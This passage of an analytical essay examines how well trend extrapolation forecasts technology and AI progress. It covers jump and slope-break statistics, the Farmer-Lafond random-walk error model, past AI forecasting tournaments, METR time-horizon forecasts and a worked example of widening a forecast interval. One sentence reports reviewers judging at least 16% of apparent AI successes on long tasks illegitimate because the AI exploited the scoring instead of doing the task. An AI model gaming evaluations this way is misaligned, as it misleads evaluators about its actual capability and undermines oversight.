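Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The image classifier AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the largest jump in computer chess was four years.

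The low rate of 100-year jumps is little reassurance to someone worried about a sudden change in AI. By this definition, the size of a jump depends on how fast the trend was already moving, so AI could change drastically without producing a large jump. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A commenter on Sempere's post considered a secret government project costing $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Even that project would have been less than four years ahead of OpenAI's compute trend, which had a doubling time of 3.4 months. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend line.

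Breaks in slope matter more for AI forecasts, and they were common. Grace found relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If this pattern holds generally, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking, and the selection bias described earlier applies here too.

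### How far costs strayed from their trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors of simple extrapolations of yearly costs for 53 technologies. These ranged from transistors to beer, but 39 were chemicals or metals. They forecast each technology's later costs from every possible past year, using only the latest six years of data available at that point, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

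They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks in a random walk permanently change the level, whereas a straight-line fit treats an unusually bad year as a temporary departure and forecasts a return to the line. A random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest log cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead.

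Two kinds of error build up. Each future year brings a new shock with variance s², so h years contribute s²h. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, and an average of m yearly changes has a variance of s²/m. An error in the drift affects every year of the forecast, so after h years it is h times as large and its variance is h² times as large. Together:

error variance = s²(h + h²/m)

In this formula h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. The full version has a correction for having to estimate s, which matters only when m is small. The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, in multiples of s:

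| Years ahead | Drift from 5 past changes | Drift from 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Farmer and Lafond's data on solar panels provide an example. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the price changed by an average of −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, h is 17, so the central forecast lowers the logarithm by 1.7, which gives a price of about 15 cents per watt. The forecast's variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, so its standard deviation is 0.76. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 4.4, so it runs from 3 cents to 67 cents.

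The formula correctly predicted how errors grow with the number of years ahead, but it underestimated their size. The actual squared errors were about twice the predicted ones, so a range labelled 95% would have contained the true cost only about 83% of the time. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that tend to persist, so that a good or bad year is often followed by another like it. With this added, the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors at nearly every forecast horizon up to 20 years. The solar range then widens to between 2 cents and $1.13, and the estimated chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013 rises from about 1% to 5%.

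This match is a weaker test than it seems, because the researchers chose the strength of the persistence to fit the errors. Estimating it directly from the individual technologies gave a much lower value. The researchers also left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so real forecasts might have been less accurate.

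Farmer and Lafond did not model trend breaks separately, but several of their series contain clear breaks, so the measured forecast errors include their effects. The breaks were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts worthless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though there is little data at that range.

Two of their findings suggest wide ranges for AI. First, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The yearly change averaged −0.02 for milk, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with −0.50 and 0.24 for transistors and −0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Second, measuring more often does not make up for a short record, because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last points. The AI trend since the arrival of reasoning models is about two years old. In a four-year forecast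 from a record that short, error in the estimated drift contributes twice as much to the variance as future shocks do.

A second trend method may not provide an independent check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend the trend in cost over time with forecasts from Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The AI Futures Project's methods could similarly agree on a date that is wrong.

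### Forecasts of AI made before 2025

Ho and colleagues tested their capability index in a similar way, but from a single starting date. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as close to the worst case, because every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model.

They also used a computer to choose where to break the trend line, and it put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept the old slope would be about 0.34 units too low after one year and 1.0 unit too low after three. The three-year error is nearly as large as the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Because the first-year error can be small even when the slope has doubled, it is a poor guide to how accurate the forecast will be in the third year.

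People did worse than the line in a tournament that began in 2022. It brought together 169 participants, some of them experts on subjects such as AI or climate, and others superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the AI results that occurred:

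| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

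Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat either a simple extrapolation of the current trend or a forecast of no change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but did not clearly beat extrapolation. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours these simple methods, so the result does not show that extrapolation is best when a trend is about to break.

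### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. They were mostly newcomers to AI who expected rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Quantity | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
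|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

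Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the predicted gains came very early. OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time of the survey, raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to about 72%.

The largest miss was on revenue. The starting figure was out of date (the true one was about $6.4 billion), but most of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

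Other forecasts were too high. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark. The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated progress in 2025, but its time-horizon forecast was more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the scenario's timeline model.

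Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, but within two months she considered that figure much too low. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. All 19 take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. One reason was that people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller jobs, so an AI that handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones.

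The horizon of about 40 hours reported in November is well below this revised guess. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is imperfect. But her revision relied heavily on one model whose horizon was very uncertain, so she may have overcorrected.

Larger panels were more cautious. In a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. These forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run pace, but METR's data since 2024 showed a doubling every three to four months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same experts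 gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Starting from Mythos Preview's level and doubling every four months, the horizon could reach eight hours in less than six months.

Forecasters closer to the field have also raised their estimates. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one of them nearly doubled their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The revision shows that recent progress surprised the forecaster, but the forecast has not resolved, and the new estimate could turn out to be less accurate than the old one.

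### Few independent tests and few breaks

Forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have more often been too low than too high, but many were published only as medians, so it is hard to say how often outcomes fell outside forecasters' ranges. The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea. If its percentages are the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, three of the four results fell outside an 80% range for the superforecasters, and one of the four did for the experts. In January, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the outcome would fall between 15 and 40 hours, and the November figure was at the upper limit of that range. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic was further from what was forecast, with less than a 4% chance under the AI Futures Project's fastest model.

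These misses are correlated. If the tournament's four AI results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended largely on the general improvement of language models, so someone who underestimated that would have been wrong on every question. The four results are therefore closer to one surprise with a probability of around 10% than to four separate ones, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect a surprise of that size now and then. The benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated in the same way, as are METR's horizons and the capability indices.

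METR's record starts in 2019 and contains only one well-supported break, a change of pace in 2024. If breaks happen at random, at a constant average rate, one in seven years is compatible at the 95% level with anything from one every 15 months to one every 276 years. If the speed-up at Anthropic is a second break, the range narrows to between one a year and one every 29 years. Even within that narrower range, the chance that the present AI trend will last another three years varies greatly.

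## What the cases share, and how to set an interval

We know of too few past breaks to estimate how soon the present AI trend will change, so we have to judge each forecast by its method. The table compares the main cases.

| Forecast | Proxy | Curve | Sudden change built in? | Rivals that fit about as well or better | Stated range | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic current collapses around 2065 | North Atlantic sea temperature | Equation with a tipping point | Yes | Cubic without a tipping point | 2037–2109 | Open |
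| Population becomes infinite in November 2026 | 24 population estimates | Hyperbola | Yes | Several separate growth periods | ± 5.5 years | About 8.3 billion people |
| Transformative AI around 2050 (Bio Anchors) | Affordable training compute | Exponential trends and an assumed threshold | Partly, through the threshold | Same trends, other thresholds | 8% by 2030, 78% by 2100 | Open; effective compute grew much faster than assumed |
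| AI handles 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Length of software tasks | Exponential, raised by judgement | No | Power law, quadratic, saturating curve | 15–40 hours (60%) | About 40 hours, on new tasks |
| Growth in task length slows after June 2025 | Length of software tasks | Logistic | Yes | Exponential | A single date | Well above the fitted ceiling |
| Task length becomes infinite between 2025 and 2027 | Length of software tasks | Hyperbola | Yes | Exponential, which fitted better | One date per exponent | Three of five dates have passed |
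| Superhuman coder in August 2027 (AI 2027's time-horizon model) | Length of software tasks | Mixture, some with shrinking doubling times | In 45% of simulations | Constant doubling time | October 2025 – 2039 | Open; corrected median November 2029 |
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Anthropic's capability scores | Two straight lines, then several extrapolations | Not in the lines | A jump and a smaller change of slope | 1.5–2.8 for the ratio of slopes | Open |
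| Singularity in 2034 | Preprints on "emergent" AI behaviour | Hyperbola, with a test for a finite date | No; four other series gave no date | Exponential | A date to the millisecond | Open |

The forecasts of infinite population and of a slowdown in task length have failed, and so have the earliest predicted dates for infinite task length. In each case the formula guaranteed the change, and the data only determined its date.

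Most of the stated ranges describe uncertainty within one chosen curve. Bio Anchors and AI 2027 mixed several assumptions, but each forecast still fixed an input that mattered a lot.

### The theory behind each curve

The forecasts also differ in how much reason there is, apart from the fit, to expect a sudden change.

Physical theory gives the ocean forecast some support, because both simple and detailed models of the Atlantic circulation can collapse. But the theory does not favour the equation that the Ditlevsens fitted. Morr and colleagues point out that their own cubic equation, which can describe a current with or without a tipping point, arises naturally from a standard simple model of the circulation. Physics therefore makes a collapse plausible but does not show that the current was approaching one in this record.

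The forecasts of an AI research explosion rely on a known feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. But as Davidson's three stages show, we can't infer from the loop's existence whether it will speed up or die away.

The forecast of a singularity in 2034 has no comparable support. Pedersen gave no reason why the number of preprints should become infinite, or why AI should change abruptly if it did.

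Von Foerster and colleagues did have a theory that larger populations are better at overcoming natural limits. But they estimated the strength of this effect from the same population figures they were extrapolating, so a good fit could not independently confirm the theory.

### When a fit supports a forecast of sudden change

These cases suggest four conditions:

- The curve could have shown no sudden change.
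- It predicts unseen data better than its rivals do.
- The result survives other reasonable ways of building the proxy.
- Separate measurements support the proposed mechanism.

They test whether a fit is good evidence. A forecast that fails all four may still come true, because an ocean current can collapse even if the forecast of its collapse was invalid.

**The fitted curve must allow for no change.** The Ditlevsens' equation fails this condition, because their main method produced a tipping date even in artificial records from a system that cannot tip. Anthropic's two-line fit passes, because the two slopes could have come out equal. Pedersen's preprint count also passes, because its procedure could report no singularity, even though it could not distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. The curve must therefore be able to reproduce the most plausible alternative, which for a growing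 series is usually an exponential rather than a straight line.

The condition can also rule out a correct forecast. If the Atlantic current is close to the kind of tipping point the Ditlevsens assumed, an equation with that tipping point built in is the right one to use.

Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models meets the condition of **predicting unseen data** over six months, although the analysts already knew that reasoning had mattered. The forum hyperbola failed even on the data used to fit it when another author compared it with an exponential fitted in the same way.

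The 1960 population formula would have scored well for thirty years on a test of population totals, but a test of growth rates would have revealed the problem in the 1970s. Forecasters should therefore test the feature that is supposed to produce the sudden change. For a forecast that AI will reach an infinite time horizon, they should test whether the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Anthropic's speed-up has not yet had such a test. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's assessment, a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with that, but the two estimates share much of their data. Someone could now record forecasts for 2027 based on the old slope, the new slope and a steepening curve, then score them on models released after the forecasts were made.

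The ocean forecast depends heavily on how its proxy is built. The predicted date moves by decades with the standard fingerprint and by up to thousands of years with other temperature datasets.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons barely moved when ErnestScribbler changed the treatment of human completion times, but it varies much more with the period chosen. METR gives a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time since 2019, using its old tasks, and 107 to 161 days since 2023, using its new ones. The two intervals do not overlap, so a forecaster who reported only one would leave out a large part of the uncertainty.

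Anthropic's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would weaken the case for a doubling. The other is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would mostly affect the comparison with other companies.

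The population forecast easily meets this condition, because any reasonable way of counting people in 1960 would have given a similar series, but the forecast was still wrong. Different proxies can also share a flaw. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Recalculating how long the tasks take humans would not remove that error.

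**Separate evidence for the mechanism** can warn a forecaster of a jump, as the speed of rockets could have done before the first intercontinental missile. Bio Anchors had only half of this evidence, because it could measure compute but had to assume how much transformative AI would need.

The amount of code, the interviews and the training data at Anthropic all give some evidence that AI is speeding up research. But outsiders can't fully check this mechanism because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. The redactions make the forecast harder for them to trust, though they don't make it less likely to be right.

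The condition also works poorly for real surprises. A forecaster who waited for a measured mechanism would probably have missed the 1987 jump in superconductors and the faster progress that came with reasoning models in 2024. When nobody has measured a mechanism, a forecaster should still allow some chance of a break, but has little basis for dating it.

The Anthropic case comes closer to meeting the conditions than any of the other forecasts of sudden change. The evidence for a steeper slope is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI will replace human researchers in 2027. The replacement forecast also depends on how capable an AI would have to be to replace them.

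### Widening a one-year forecast

A forecaster can use the same four sources of doubt to build an interval. Suppose the best AI now has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, and we want to forecast the horizon in 12 months. If it doubles every d months:

horizon in 12 months = 20 × 2^(12/d)

With a four-month doubling time, there are three doublings and the forecast is 160 hours. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 months, the forecast ranges from 127 to 215 hours. Many published forecasts stop at this point.

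The range is too narrow even for this step. According to Metavert, METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval would give a range of 99 to 228 hours. The example uses the narrower range to show how much the other errors add.

The next error is in the starting level. METR finds that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling. If both errors reached their extremes together, the range would be 64 to 431 hours. That is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because they would rarely both be so large in the same direction. Independent errors combine through their squares. The error in the doubling time is worth about 0.38 doublings over the year, so the total is:

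√(1² + 0.38²) = 1.07 doublings

Since 2^1.07 is 2.1, we divide and multiply 160 hours by 2.1, which gives 76 to 336 hours.

This assumes that the starting estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But METR's correction for errors in the human times would lower the estimate by 0% to 60%. A forecaster who trusted that analysis would start from a lower estimate as well as widen the range.

The largest remaining doubt is about the curve. The example uses three, each with the same error of a factor of 2.1 in either direction:

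| Curve | Weight | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 50% | 160 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 30% | 66 hours |
| First doubling in four months, each later one 20% shorter | 20% | 344 hours |

The seven-month curve follows the long-run pace, and one reason to include it is that *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown. The third curve is superexponential. Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, so the horizon reaches infinity after 20 months. The forecast depends strongly on that 20%. The horizon after a year would be 209 hours if each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, and about 1,760 hours if each were 30% shorter.

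To combine the curves, a computer picks one at random according to the weights, then picks a starting level and a pace from their ranges and records the resulting horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of the results after many thousands of repetitions.

| Sources of error included | 95% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 127–215 hours | 1.7 |
| Doubling time and starting level | 76–336 hours | 4.4 |
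| Doubling time, starting level and choice of curve | 39–534 hours | 14 |

The final distribution has a median of about 146 hours, close to the original forecast, but the ratio of the top of its range to the bottom is eight times as large as the original's.

The final range still leaves out future shocks. The error formula for technology costs in the previous section adds a shock for each year ahead. If the typical yearly shock were half a doubling, the range in the middle row of the table would widen to 59–437 hours, and the range in the bottom row would widen too.

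Moderate changes to the weights have a fairly small effect on the final range. Halving the weight of the seven-month curve and giving the difference to the four-month curve raises the bottom of the range from 39 to 45 hours. Doubling the weight of the superexponential curve, with the extra taken from the four-month curve, raises the top from 534 to 616 hours. Leaving out a curve can have a larger effect. For example, adding a plateau at the present level, with 10% taken from the four-month curve, lowers the bottom from 39 to 16 hours.

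### Checking an interval

A simulation tests whether an interval would work if we knew the truth. The forecaster chooses a curve as the truth, creates many artificial records with realistic errors, applies the whole forecasting method to each, and counts how often the interval contains the right answer. For the three ranges in the example, the results would be:

| Range | If doublings take four months | If doublings take seven months | If doublings keep getting shorter |
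|---|---|---|---|
| 127–215 hours | 51% | 4% | 10% |
| 76–336 hours | 95% | 35% | 47% |
| 39–534 hours | over 99% | 92% | 88% |

The ranges here move up and down with each simulated estimate of the starting level. The middle range has 95% coverage only if the four-month curve is right. The widest range has 95% coverage on average, if each curve's weight is taken as the probability that the curve is right, but its coverage is somewhat lower if one of the less likely curves is right.

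That average is a weaker standard than Morr and colleagues' requirement that a confidence interval reach 95% coverage whatever the true parameters are. A forecaster using a mixture of curves should therefore report the worst case as well as the average.

A simulation cannot include a possibility that nobody thought of, so a backtest, an out-of-sample test that starts from some past date, is also worth running. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of about 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. A forecaster who used only the long-run trend, with METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time and a factor-of-two error in the starting level, would have forecast 1.6 to 6.8 hours for a year later. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours.

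A mixture of curves would have done better. METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If the forecaster had on that basis given 60% to the seven-month curve, 30% to the four-month curve and 10% to the superexponential one, the range would have been 1.7 to 22 hours, which includes the result. But we chose those weights with hindsight, and a strict backtest would use weights written down at the time.

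The same result can update the weights. Each curve's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the result under that curve

The calculation should also allow for error in the result. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a measurement of 12 hours is only moderate evidence against the seven-month curve. With that error included, the weights become about 54% for the four-month curve, 28% for the seven-month curve and 19% for the superexponential curve, close to those in the worked example. Treating 12 hours as exact would have cut the seven-month curve's weight to less than 1%, which is far too confident a conclusion to draw from one uncertain measurement.

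Averaging the ends of the models' ranges is the wrong way to combine them. For the three curves in the example, it gives 80 to 354 hours, which is narrower than the correct 39 to 534. Averaging hides the disagreement between the curves, and showing that disagreement is the main reason to use several.

Backtests of AI forecasts will remain weak for some time because METR's record since 2019 contains only about seven separate one-year periods. An interval with true coverage of 95% would pass all seven tests 70% of the time, and one with true coverage of 80% would still pass them all 21% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be encouraging, but it would not rule out an interval that was much too narrow. Using overlapping years adds tests but little independent evidence.

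People may also work to make a forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which chip companies adopted as a shared plan. Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Its long success partly reflects companies' efforts to keep up with it, so it may overstate how well one can extrapolate trends that nobody is trying to maintain.

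### Acting on a wide interval

Even a range as wide as 39 to 534 hours can be useful, because many decisions depend on whether the horizon will pass some level, not on its exact value. The same distribution gives about a 77% chance that the horizon will exceed 80 hours, or two working weeks, which is quite useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for AI that can do two-week projects.

Greater doubt about a date makes both much earlier and much later dates more likely, so it is not in itself a reason to expect the event later, as another version of the objection assumes. Suppose a forecaster's median for some event is ten years away, and the 95% range is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, or about 7 to 15 years. The chance that the event occurs within five years is only about 0.04%. If the forecaster keeps the same median but widens the range to a factor of four in either direction,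 or 2.5 to 40 years, that chance rises to 16%. The chance that the event takes more than 20 years rises by the same amount.

Widening the range can change the decision. If preparing cost $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the event came within five years, the expected saving would be about $8,000 with the narrow range and $3.3 million with the wide one, so preparing would be worthwhile only with the wide range. If the same preparation cost $5 million, it would not be worthwhile with either range.

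Doubt about whether an event will happen at all instead makes every date less likely. If there is a 50% chance that the event never happens, the chance of it happening within five years falls from 16% to 8%, which is still about 200 times the chance in the narrow forecast. Correcting a biased method can also move both ends of the range later, as removing the penalty did for the ocean forecast. So a critique of a date can be a reason to expect a later event, but the critic has to show which way the error goes.

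Morr and colleagues think that nobody should give a specific time frame for the current's collapse to the public or policymakers, who might mistake it for reliable information. They do support cutting emissions, and the case for that does not depend on knowing the decade of the collapse, because the damage would be enormous and emissions cause other harm as well.

A similar argument applies to AI research. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, and doubts that society could handle that. Preparations that would help with or without an explosion can start before the dispute about it is settled.

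Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a conflict they consider unlikely. They would time each measure according to the evidence it needs. Support for workers, for instance, can respond to job losses as they appear. For other measures, they suggest agreeing in advance on triggers that would force a review, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

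A trigger only works if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a safety measure takes nine months to put in place, the trigger is a horizon of 80 hours, and the measure has to be ready before the horizon reaches 640 hours, three doublings later. Those doublings take 21 months if the doubling time is seven months and 12 months if it is four, so there is enough time in both cases. On the superexponential curve in the example, they take about six months, and the measure would come too late. The example gave that curve a 20% weight, so anyone who finds a 20% chance of failure unacceptable would need to set the trigger lower or start work before the horizon reaches it.
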